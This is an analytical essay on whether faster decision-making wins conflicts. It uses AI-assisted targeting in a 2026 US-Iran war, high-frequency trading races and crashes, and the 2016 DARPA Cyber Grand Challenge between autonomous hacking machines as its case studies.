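Before an air strike, someone has to spot a possible target in images, messages or old files, identify it, check that attacking it is lawful, choose a weapon and assign an aircraft or ship. A crew then loads and delivers the weapon, and analysts assess the damage. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools turned "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He must have meant desk work, such as sorting intelligence or matching weapons to targets, as software did in the Air Force's Las Vegas experiments.

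Cutting an hour to a second is a 3,600-fold speedup, but the number of targets hit grew far less. Caine said the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the first 24 hours of the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition struck over 150, according to Lieutenant General David Deptula, whom Just Security cites. The 2026 campaign therefore hit roughly seven times as many targets in its first day, and better weapons must explain part of that increase.

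The pace also dropped after the first day. Heinrichs's *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets by the 7 April ceasefire. That leaves about 12,000 for the next 38 days, or about 315 a day, less than a third of the opening rate. The software presumably worked as fast in March as it had in February, but bombs, aircraft and rested crews were limited, and many of the best targets were gone. Planners must also have chosen some of the first day's targets before the war, so that day's total is weak evidence of how quickly AI found them.

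### The school in Minab

On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Oktenli reports that the US military's preliminary findings trace the strike to targeting data about nine years out of date. The building had been part of the military compound next door before it became a school.

He blames the speed of the targeting cycle. In June 2025, planners confirmed every pairing of weapon and target before the bombers left. In 2026, he argues, the cycle shrank to seconds, which removed the time when someone would have checked the data. He accepts that a few nuclear sites watched for years are easier to strike accurately than a long list of targets drawn up in days, and that such errors happened before AI, as when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

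The Belgrade example weakens his argument more than he allows, because staff at that time worked at human speed and still bombed the wrong building. He also does not establish that an AI tool selected the school. More deliberation alone would not have helped, because the file was nine years old and someone needed to check it against a recent picture.

If each check took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about a day's work for 20 analysts. Software could have done a first pass much faster. The attackers could therefore have checked the targets without losing much speed. Oktenli's narrower complaint, that no step required anyone to confirm that the data was still accurate, is more convincing than his claim that speed removed the check. Speed still makes such a gap more dangerous, because a flawed process can approve hundreds of targets before anyone learns of the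 first mistake.

Allies may also need the interval. NATO countries can refuse to take part in a strike that breaks their own rules, but their officers need time to examine the target first. Neda Bolourchi, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, warns that if targeting becomes too fast for decisions to be explained, its speed can become a strategic liability. A mistake can also slow the attacker down. In 1991, American aircraft killed hundreds of civilians at Al Firdos in Baghdad, and the outcry led to restrictions on strikes near the city centre for the rest of the war.

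### Commands that could act without orders

Iran fired drones and missiles across the region from the first day, although the air campaign had killed much of its high command. It had spent two decades preparing to keep fighting after such losses. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) describes how the Revolutionary Guard reorganised itself into 31 separate commands, each with its own weapons, intelligence and command system. Iranian planners had watched the United States defeat centralised regimes within weeks by striking their leaders.

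Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. This is pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates the authority to act without asking.

Boyd's mechanism works only against a side that needs updates to carry out its plans. A provincial commander with missiles, a list of targets and permission to fire does not need to know what happened in Tehran an hour ago. Airfields and ports do not move, so most of his information stays useful for months. The attackers could complete a hundred decision cycles without making his instructions obsolete. French commanders in 1940 also had strong forces, but many waited for orders that came too late.

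Mosaic defence also resembles the German army's reliance on shared aims, which Boyd admired. Iran's allies abroad seem to have worked similarly. A source close to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, told The National that these groups had a shared understanding but no central command room. But in early March, Hezbollah was fully at war while the Houthis in Yemen stayed out.

This independence weakened the leadership's control. When Iranian forces struck Oman, Araghchi called it a mistake by units that the leadership could not reach directly. He had an obvious motive for disowning the attack, but if he was telling the truth, the high command was partly paralysed, because it could not direct some of its forces even though they kept fighting. Some of their strikes left Iran diplomatically isolated by hitting Gulf states that had lobbied for peace talks.

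Pre-delegation probably mattered most in the first days. Khamenei's son Mojtaba soon succeeded him, and according to Just Security, the Revolutionary Guard's authority may even have grown. By June, Iran had a government that could sign an agreement, so the recovery of its leadership also helped a good deal in sustaining it over the following months. Killing leaders works best against a regime that depends on one irreplaceable person or a rigid hierarchy, and Iran's regime did not depend on either.

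A follower of Boyd could object that the United States never followed up its opening attack. Just Security accepts that the attack was inside Iran's OODA loop but says no other operation was ready to exploit the disruption. In Iraq in 2003, early strikes on the leadership helped coalition forces attack the Republican Guard sooner. In 2026, the advantage faded, and the later pattern of strikes and pauses gave Iran time to adapt. This is a reasonable defence of tempo as part of a larger plan, but it means accepting that the shock did not last.

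### Why Iranian launches fell

The best evidence against mosaic defence is the fall in Iran's rate of fire. Heinrichs, of the Hudson Institute, finds that missile and drone launches fell by about 90% in the first 100 hours. On 25 March, US Central Command still put the reduction at more than 90%. If pre-delegation had worked perfectly, the provincial commands could have kept firing at their early rate until they ran short of weapons.

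Heinrichs attributes the fall in launches to Iran's reduced ability to attack, but her figures do not separate the possible causes. Bombs may have destroyed launchers or buried them in their tunnels. Crews may have lost contact with their commanders and not known what to do, or they may have been saving missiles. These causes can also combine. If half the launchers survive but fire only a fifth as often as before, launches fall by 90%.

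How launches recover gives some indication of why they fell. Buried launchers can return to use once crews dig them out, but destroyed ones have to be replaced. Giustozzi's *The Iranian Armed Forces and the Third Gulf War* cites reports from April and May that Iran was repairing its missile bunkers and recovering buried missiles, as well as a report that US intelligence believed Iran still had significant launch capability.

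Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) lists later Iranian strikes on Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Iraq and Jordan, and finds that Iran chose its targets more selectively than before to get the most strategic value from each strike. This suggests Iran was deliberately rationing its weapons, though a shortage could have forced it to.

Destruction, burial and rationing together more likely explain most of the fall in launches than confusion does. Confusion probably mattered mainly in the first few days. It should have faded as units restored contact, though continued bombing might have kept some units confused, and launches were still low more than three weeks later.

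A fast targeting cycle could also have reduced launches by making crews cautious, without confusing anyone. A crew that expects to be bombed within minutes of firing has good reason to stay in its tunnel. This would be a benefit of tempo, but the crews could start firing again once the aircraft left.

### The strait, the stockpiles and the talks

Iran's most effective response also came quickly. Within 24 hours of the first attacks, ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, was 81% lower than on 22 February, according to the Modern War Institute. Only four crude oil tankers passed through on 1 March, compared with a January average of 24 a day. Iran could achieve this without defeating the US Navy because it only had to make the risk unacceptable to shipowners, insurers and crews, who could each decide to stay away without waiting for anyone else.

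Iran had the shorter cycle at the strait because its drones could reach a tanker within minutes of leaving the coast. Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco explain in *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history*, published by Breaking Defense, that Iranian fire had pushed many American ships and aircraft back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. The Americans could still bomb fixed targets from there, but to protect ships they needed forces close enough to intercept a drone before it arrived.

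The United States also blockaded Iran's oil exports, and the conflict became a test of which side could hold out longer. According to intelligence assessments, Iran could bear the blockade for at least 90 to 120 days, while fuel prices put pressure on Washington and its allies. The air war was also using up American weapons. The Soufan Center estimates that an Iranian Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. Bolourchi estimates that the United States may need three years or more to restore its stocks of several critical weapons. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that by late August the war was also reducing American political support.

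Negotiations moved more slowly than the bombing. The April ceasefire was supposed to last two weeks. On 17 June, President Donald Trump signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Ten days later, the two sides were exchanging strikes again after a dispute over an attack on a cargo ship. RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Agrees To Further Talks With Iran* reports that Trump then declared the ceasefire over but agreed to keep talking.

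Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) describes another pause in August. In late September, negotiators in New York were exploring a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz in return for an end to the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). A computer could have drafted such a deal in seconds, but Iran still refused to give up uranium enrichment. Shipping was also slow to recover, with traffic through the strait in mid-November about 65% below its prewar level, according to Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026).

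| Process | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Desk work done with AI tools | Seconds, compared with hours or days before | Cooper, in RUSI |
| Striking the first 1,000 targets | 24 hours | Just Security |
| 81% fall in traffic through the strait | 24 hours | Modern War Institute |
| 90% fall in Iranian launches | 100 hours | Heinrichs |
| From the first attack to the first ceasefire | 38 days | Heinrichs |
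| From the first attack to the first signed agreement | 109 days | Associated Press |
| Recovery of traffic through the strait | Incomplete after more than 8 months | Schuler |
| Restoring key American weapons stocks | 3 years or more | Modern War Institute |

### Military success and strategic disappointment

Heinrichs regards the campaign as a military success. In her view, it took less than six weeks to greatly reduce Iran's ability to attack beyond its borders, and it put the United States in a position to lead an effort to reopen the strait. Trump was still making a similar case on 9 November, telling reporters that Iran "militarily is effectively over", according to Naharnet's *Trump sees 'positive momentum' on Iran after Qatar PM talks* (2026).

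Chatham House concluded in July that the war had not achieved its central aims. The regime had survived, was still firing missiles, and had added control of the strait to its red lines. Just Security reached a similar conclusion after five months, noting that the strait had been open when the operation began. Bremer and Grieco think the United States won a war of destruction but lost the more important war of disruption.

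The two verdicts are compatible, because the first is about the damage to Iran's forces and the second is about what that damage achieved. The second is more persuasive as a judgement on the whole war. Heinrichs wrote in the spring, when it was still reasonable to expect the damage to lead soon to an open strait and a better settlement. Just Security points out that American aims kept shifting between weakening Iran's forces, changing its regime and reopening the strait, so no single measure of success would satisfy everyone.

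Neither verdict isolates the effect of speed. The United States and Israel had control of the air as well as faster staff work, while Iran had a vital strait off its coast, years of preparation and more at stake. It is impossible to know how the war would have gone without the AI tools. A slower campaign might have produced the same stalemate or left Iran with many more working launchers.

Comparing many wars is more informative, though it reveals little about AI. Robert Pape studied more than 30 air campaigns for his 1996 book *Bombing to Win*. He found that bombing coerced an enemy most effectively when it made the enemy's military plan unworkable, and that killing leaders had a much weaker record. Iran's plan was to keep shipping under threat, and the bombing did not stop Iran from doing so. The war therefore fits a pattern that Pape found long before militaries used AI for targeting.

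The June 2025 raid is the closest comparison, since it involved the same two countries, but its aim was much narrower. The raid went smoothly but left questions about Iran's nuclear programme unresolved. Trump said the raid had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability, yet within a year his government gave the programme as a reason for war. In August 2026, inspectors still could not verify where much of Iran's enriched uranium was.

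By December, the fighting had eased but the war was not over. Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude oil a day in November, roughly 80% of the prewar level, according to the Associated Press's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast. But the situation is fragile* (2026). About two-thirds of it went through the strait, in a shipping lane that American forces protect, and pipelines carried much of the rest.

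Iran said in mid-November that the path to a deal was open, but it also attacked Bahrain twice in three days (The Star, *Iran says path to US deal is open as oil falls*, 2026). By the end of the month, it had stationed ground troops on its southern coast and on islands near the strait (Ship & Bunker, *Oil Hurtles Toward 18% Monthly Loss*, 2026). It was stepping up attacks on shipping, and 26 seafarers had died since February. Tankers were crossing at night with their location systems and mobile phones switched off.

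## High-frequency trading

In the war with Iran, bombs, crews and stockpiles limited what faster staff work could achieve. Most of those limits don't apply on a stock exchange, where an action is an electronic message that takes effect as soon as the exchange's computer processes it. High-frequency trading firms run programs that send and cancel orders within microseconds, and since the 2000s they have traded alongside much slower investors. Their results show what a faster actor can gain when it faces almost no physical limits.

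### How a race works

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers for each share. Market makers post many of them, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread. Suppose a market maker in London offers to sell 800 shares at £20.005 each while the best buyer offers £20.00. Prices can move only in half-penny steps, or ticks.

1. In Chicago, the price of a contract on American shares jumps.
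2. British shares usually follow, so the London shares are now worth slightly more and the market maker's offer is out of date.
3. Several firms' programs receive the Chicago price at almost the same moment. Some send orders to buy the 800 shares, while the market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer.
4. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The first buy order takes all the shares, and everyone else, including the market maker, learns that they were too late.
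5. A few seconds later, the best buyer offers £20.005 and the cheapest seller asks £20.01.

The winner paid £20.005 for shares now worth £20.0075, the midpoint of the two new prices. It gained a quarter of a penny per share, or £2 on a purchase of £16,004, and the market maker lost the same £2. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

Even in high-frequency trading, deciding takes up little of the loop. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) divides a trading program's loop into the decision, the order's trip to the exchange, the exchange's processing and the return of news to the program. The last three together take about 29 microseconds, and the decision takes only a few. If the decision takes three microseconds, deciding instantly would shorten the loop by less than a tenth. Firms therefore spend heavily on shorter cables, microwave links and space close to the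 exchange's computers.

### Why speed keeps paying

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that competition doesn't eliminate these profits, even when every firm is equally fast. An exchange that processes messages one at a time has to process one firm's message first, even if all the firms saw the same news at the same instant and used identical equipment.

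Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, gives the odds that a firm will fail to cancel an outdated offer to sell a share before a rival accepts it. If N equally fast firms are watching the share, the firm that posted the offer tries to cancel while the other N − 1 try to buy, so it loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N. With ten firms, it loses 90% of the time.

Market makers recover these losses by charging everyone a wider spread. In the model, the spread settles where

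a × h = b × Pr(J > h) × E(J − h | J > h)

- a is the number of trades that ordinary investors make in a day.
- h is half the spread, which an investor pays on each trade.
- b is the number of times a day that public news changes the share's value.
- J is the size of such a change. Pr(J > h) is the chance that it exceeds h, and the last term is the average excess when it does.

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is what the races are worth. Suppose investors make 90 trades a day and the asset's value jumps by 10 pence ten times a day. Half the spread is then 1 penny, so investors pay 90 pence a day, and each of the ten jumps is worth 9 pence to whoever wins the race.

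More firms join until the cost of being fast uses up the prize:

a × h = N × c

Here c is the amount each firm spends on speed per day. If c is 18 pence, five firms take part and together spend the whole 90 pence. Investors pay for all the cables and chips, and the firms only break even. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm has to buy speed to protect its own offers, but they all pay and none gains an advantage.

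Budish, Cramton and Shim compared the prices of a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that both follow the S&P 500 share index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from exploiting a gap hardly changed. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities. The cable cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but faster links soon made it obsolete.

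*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines cryptocurrency traders who exploit price differences through a quick sequence of trades. For one kind of this trading on the exchange Binance, the most common delays fell from 70 to 80 milliseconds to under 10, and profit per sequence also fell. Competition may have reduced both the profit available and the time traders had to capture it.

### The London measurements

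Aquilina and colleagues used data from the London Stock Exchange covering its 350 largest companies over 43 trading days. The data contained 2.2 billion messages, including failed orders.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a response to the first. This cutoff averaged about 200 microseconds. Chance alone would put two relevant messages that close together once or twice a day in a large company's shares, but the paper found 537 races a day, or about one a minute.

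Races to trade a large company's stock took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms had more than 80% of both the wins and the losses. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races, a message that had arrived second won because of random delays inside the exchange.

The average race was worth about half a tick, as in the £2 example, and about a fifth of races were losing trades judged by the price a second later. The cost spread over all trading outside races was 0.53 basis points (0.0053%), or about £53 for a pension fund buying £1 million of shares.

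Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London's, and the results also depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| | Within 50 microseconds | Main method | Within 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races per day in a large company's shares | 297 | 537 | 800 |
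| Share of all trading | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Cost spread over all trading, in basis points | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Fall in the cost of trading if races ended | 7% | 17% | 42% |

The widest definition probably includes some traders who were not racing. The narrowest leaves out slower firms that were.

The same method gives about $7 billion worldwide for 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. Chicago Booth's *How to Calculate How Much High-Frequency Trading Costs Investors* compares these sums with share markets worth $95 trillion. In 2023 Budish described a speed race worth tens of billions a year, presumably including bonds, currencies and other assets. More recent data from the Chicago exchange CME show orders bunching together on the same timescale as the London races. Maciejewski considers races the leading explanation, but the exchange's public data omit the failed orders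 that would confirm it.

### Who pays for the races

Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers taken in London's races but took only about 20% of them. They also rarely tried to cancel in time, doing so in about 8% of the races that affected them, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower firm realises its offer is out of date, it has already learned that the offer was taken.

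The contest is even more one-sided in dark pools, private trading venues that often take their prices from a public exchange. *Engineered Simultaneity* cites a study in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99% of trades at out-of-date prices. But the potential profits from such prices can be small. Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate of £4.2 million a year in British dark pools.

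Slower investors could still make decisions, and they stayed in the market. A pension fund can ignore nearly all of the fast firms' moves because it plans to hold its shares for twenty years. A market maker has to account for those moves, but it can do so in advance by charging a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues think the added trading cost matters to large investors but need not worry ordinary households saving for retirement. They also point out that trading became much cheaper overall as computers replaced people on trading floors, so a slow investor may be better off among fast machines than when everyone was slow.

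Fast firms that fall slightly behind may be in the most danger. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, says rivals at the Eurex exchange gained 3.2 nanoseconds by sending corrupted messages ahead of their orders, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding*. Light travels about a metre in that time. Eurex explains that starting an order early helps because the first bytes of a message reserve a place in the queue at a network switch.

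Mosaic says the practice cost other firms €75 million and brought Mosaic itself close to insolvency. Eurex denies the accusation (Global Trading, *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*). But the exchange announced that it would change how it monitors messages from April 2026, and traders told Global Trading that this would end the practice (*Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*).

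### One fast trader, fewer rules or another aim

The toll is small partly because of conditions that a conflict might not share. One is that several firms are about equally fast. A single fast trader would win every race against slow market makers and could stop spending on extra speed. In Aquilina and colleagues' extension of Budish's model, slow market makers need the same spread as fast ones to break even, so investors might pay about the same as now while the fast trader kept the money that its rivals would have spent on cables.

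Five billion dollars a year would make that trader rich, but it is only about 0.005% of the value of the world's shares. To become dominant, the trader would have to do more than trade against outdated offers. If it could also predict prices much better than anyone else, market makers would lose on many more of their trades and might widen their spreads sharply or withdraw.

Exchange rules also limit how much the slower trader can lose in each race. A market maker who offers 800 shares at £20.005 has to sell at most 800 in that race, and the winner has to pay the agreed price. Exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards if the prices were obviously wrong. A headquarters that responds too late to an attack has no such protection.

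A firm that trades for profit has reasons for restraint, since it stops using strategies that lose money and needs slower traders to come back the next day. An adversary that wanted to damage the market could accept losses and would not care whether anyone came back. Nobody has tested this deliberately, but two accidents give some idea of what might happen, because in each a program kept trading at high speed regardless of the price.

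### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share indexes fell 9% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, wiping out more than a trillion dollars within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*. Most shares had recovered by three o'clock.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account that autumn. They traced the crash to a mutual fund company that began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts follow the S&P 500 index, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. TraderPlanet quotes the regulators' estimate that the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that it was widely reported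 to be Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

The problem was that trading volume can rise without any new buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though nobody has become more willing to hold the contracts. The extra selling gives the fast traders more contracts to pass on, which raises volume again.

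In 14 seconds just after 2:45, during the flash crash, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

Other traders bought the cheaper contracts and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved further than their programs allowed. This left fewer buyers, so prices moved even further. Some orders met only placeholder offers that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

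A five-second halt in E-mini trading stopped the price of the contracts from falling. Shares took longer to recover, as people checked their data and systems and began to buy again.

#### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, replied that its market had functioned properly and that the sale was a legitimate way to reduce risk. In a longer extract quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME added that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale.

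These figures are a weak defence. The program's rule was meant to keep its share of trading at about 9%, so it would have stayed near that level however much harm it did. Comparing the program's trading with total volume also doesn't show the shortage of people willing to hold the contracts. When fast traders exchange 27,000 contracts and keep 200, the volume is 135 times the net buying.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that people in the industry also doubted the regulators' account, and some questioned the hot-potato explanation. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared trading records for 6 May with those of the previous three days and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This is good evidence against the idea that these firms suddenly turned on the market or panicked.

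High-frequency traders could have done harm in the crash without changing how they traded, because the same rule can have different effects in different conditions. A trader who quickly sells whatever he has just bought does little damage when long-term buyers are waiting, but without them he sells to another trader following the same rule. Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, quotes a study by the economist Albert Menkveld that attributes the crash to the interaction between traders rather than to any one of them. That explanation fits both the unchanged trading pattern and the regulators' account of the feedback.

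In 2015, US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which is creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His large E-mini orders were decoys aimed at trading programs much faster than he was. They may have added to the pressure on prices, but the feedback could have occurred without him.

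### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. No fast opponent caused the loss. A 2013 SEC order against the company describes what went wrong.

Knight had written new software for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that morning. A technician missed one of the company's eight servers when installing it. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. When the market opened, the server still running the old software responded to that setting by starting Power Peg.

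Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It had once counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting to another part of the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked. As a result, the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders.

The flash crash involved a harmful feedback loop in which heavy trading caused more selling. Knight's server, by contrast, lacked the feedback that should have stopped it. In Boyd's terms, it acted repeatedly without observing the results. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second.

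Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which increased the losses.

Faster thinking might have helped Knight's staff find the fault sooner, but a limit on the company's total position could have stopped the trading before anyone understood what was wrong. Knight lost roughly as much in those 45 minutes as all of Britain's latency races were worth in five years. Investors rescued the company with $400 million within days, and in 2013 it merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm.

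## Machine-speed cyber conflict from the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge to 2026

The rules of an exchange limit what a fast trader can take from a slow one. An intruder in a computer network follows no such rules and has most of the fast trader's other advantages. It observes by reading code and network traffic, decides by computing and acts by sending messages, so it need not wait for trucks or ammunition. Once it has found a way into a program, it can use the same method against every computer that runs that version. Thinking should therefore make up nearly the whole cycle, and by Amdahl's law a machine that thinks much faster should also act much faster.

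### Seven machines in Las Vegas

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this idea in the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines attacked one another's software and defended their own while their builders could only watch. DARPA (2016) wanted machines that could find and fix flaws within seconds. It cited estimates that a flaw typically lasted ten months before anyone found and patched it.

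Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the game, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or just under six minutes each. Every machine ran its own copies of about 15 programs at a time, and the organisers swapped programs in and out until they had used 82. The machines had never seen the programs before, and each program contained a deliberate flaw. A machine had four things to do:

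1. Find a flaw. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, used two main methods. One fed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see which made it crash. The other treated the input as an unknown and solved equations to reach a particular part of the code. According to Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, the first method uncovered 67% of the flaws Mayhem found, often after the second had led it to the right place.
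2. Prove the flaw. A crash was not enough. The machine had to show that it could take control of a rival's copy or read a secret from its memory.
3. Write a patch. Mayhem strengthened the whole program against common kinds of attack and added checks around any flaw it had found. It then ran tests to make sure the program still worked as before.
4. Decide whether to deploy the patch. A patch that slowed the program by more than 5% cost points, so keeping the flawed original was sometimes the better choice.

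Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring system they designed. In each round, a machine's score for each program was

100 × A × S × E

- A is availability, from 0 to 1. It fell if the program stopped working properly or became slower or larger.
- S is security, which was 2 if no rival broke into the program in that round and 1 if any did.
- E is evaluation, which was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine broke into.

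A perfect round was worth 400 points per program. A machine that did nothing got 200 if no opponent attacked it successfully and 100 if one did.

### Why patching at once lost points

Replacing a program took it out of service for one round, so it scored zero that round. The organisers wanted this penalty to reflect the harm downtime does in the real world. They also gave every rival a copy of the new version to study.

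This made the timing of a patch a gamble. Suppose a program earns 200 points a round until a rival breaks in, and 100 a round after that. Patching in advance costs 200 points. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. If one does come, and the machine takes k rounds to respond, waiting costs 100k points for the break-ins and another 200 for the replacement. Patching in advance is therefore better only if the chance of an attack is greater than

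2/(2 + k)

A machine that can respond to an attack after one round should patch in advance only if the attack is more than 67% likely. For a machine that takes six rounds, the threshold is 25%. In the final, the machines broke into only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%, so even the slower machine did better to wait. Fast machines gained the most from waiting because they would lose little if an attack came.

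Mechanical Phish, built by a group of hackers at the University of California at Santa Barbara, did the opposite. A few hours before the final, its builders decided that it should deploy each patch as soon as the patch was ready. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recalculated the machine's score under other policies and concluded that this decision had kept it from first place. In *the only winning move*, the security researcher fuzyll (2016) made a similar calculation for a machine that did nothing.

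| Machine and policy | Points | Actual or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish, patching only after finding its own way in | 271,506 | Simulated |
| Mayhem (first place) | 270,042 | Actual |
| Mechanical Phish, never patching | 267,065 | Simulated |
| Xandra (second place) | 262,036 | Actual |
| A machine that does nothing, according to fuzyll | 258,500 | Simulated |
| A machine that does nothing, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues | 255,678 | Simulated |
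| Mechanical Phish, patching at once (third place) | 254,452 | Actual |

In the simulation, a machine that did nothing would have finished third and won $750,000. The simulated scores may be somewhat too high, because rivals might have attacked an unpatched machine more successfully. Still, Mechanical Phish broke into 15 programs, more than any other machine, and finished only third.

### How Mayhem stalled and still won

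Mayhem waited for signs of danger before it patched. Its builders assumed that rivals would also find any flaw Mayhem found within two seconds of starting to look. Members of the team told Vamosi, in *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, that Mayhem also sent rivals inputs that crashed a program without breaking into it. The team hoped this would make rivals waste a round on a patch.

Other machines also used deception. One added an obvious flaw to most of its patched programs. An attacker could find and exploit the flaw in analysis, but it was unreachable on the contest's own hardware. Several rivals tried to exploit it and failed. They could study code far faster than any person, but their analysis was wrong about what would happen in the game.

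Around the middle of the game, Mayhem stopped submitting patches and attacks. It was still using plenty of power, but it had fallen behind on incoming data and was responding to rounds that were already over. Its builders never found the cause. They asked to restart it, but DARPA refused, and they assumed they had lost.

This was very close to command paralysis, yet Mayhem won. After 40 rounds, by fuzyll's figures, it was about 11,900 points ahead of a machine that did nothing. Over the remaining 56 rounds, it scored about 400 points less than such a machine would have. Xandra trailed Mayhem by 9,000 points after 40 rounds and closed that gap by only about 1,000.

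Mayhem survived while unable to respond because its rivals were breaking into few programs by then and the patches it had already deployed kept working. Such a failure is disastrous only if the opponent can do damage in the meantime.

### Mayhem against people

The next day, Mayhem competed against 14 human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. It finished last with 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the next team, while the winning team, PPP, scored 113,555. But the contest's organisers, LegitBS (2016), noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times.

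DEF CON's format suited people better than DARPA's. DARPA's final had dozens of programs, mostly easy or medium in difficulty, and lasted nine hours, while DEF CON had about a dozen very hard ones and lasted for days. Speed helps a machine most when there are many problems and little time for each. With two days for a few hard problems, good human hackers had time to use their intuition about where to look.

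Mayhem was also handicapped at DEF CON by network traffic records that swapped the sender and receiver, as its team explained in another episode of Vamosi's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*. Human players noticed the mistake and corrected for it in their heads, but Mayhem could not interpret the traffic until its team captain, Alex Rebert, spent much of a night fixing the problem. In Boyd's terms, the fault was in orientation, and processing the records faster would not have helped.

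Even so, Mayhem sometimes beat the experts. George Hotz of PPP, known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was still working out how to exploit an awkward flaw when Mayhem used it against his team. Mechanical Phish worked alongside its human builders at DEF CON, in a team that finished tenth. The machine found more than half of the flaws the team discovered, by building on what people had tried.

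### What the game left out

The game removed most of what slows cyber conflict elsewhere. Its programs were small and ran on a simplified operating system with seven basic functions, compared with more than 300 in Linux. A patch took effect after one round without anyone's approval. The machines did not have to choose a victim, trick an employee or move from one computer to the next. The organisers also limited the number of attacks so that nobody could win by flooding a rival with traffic.

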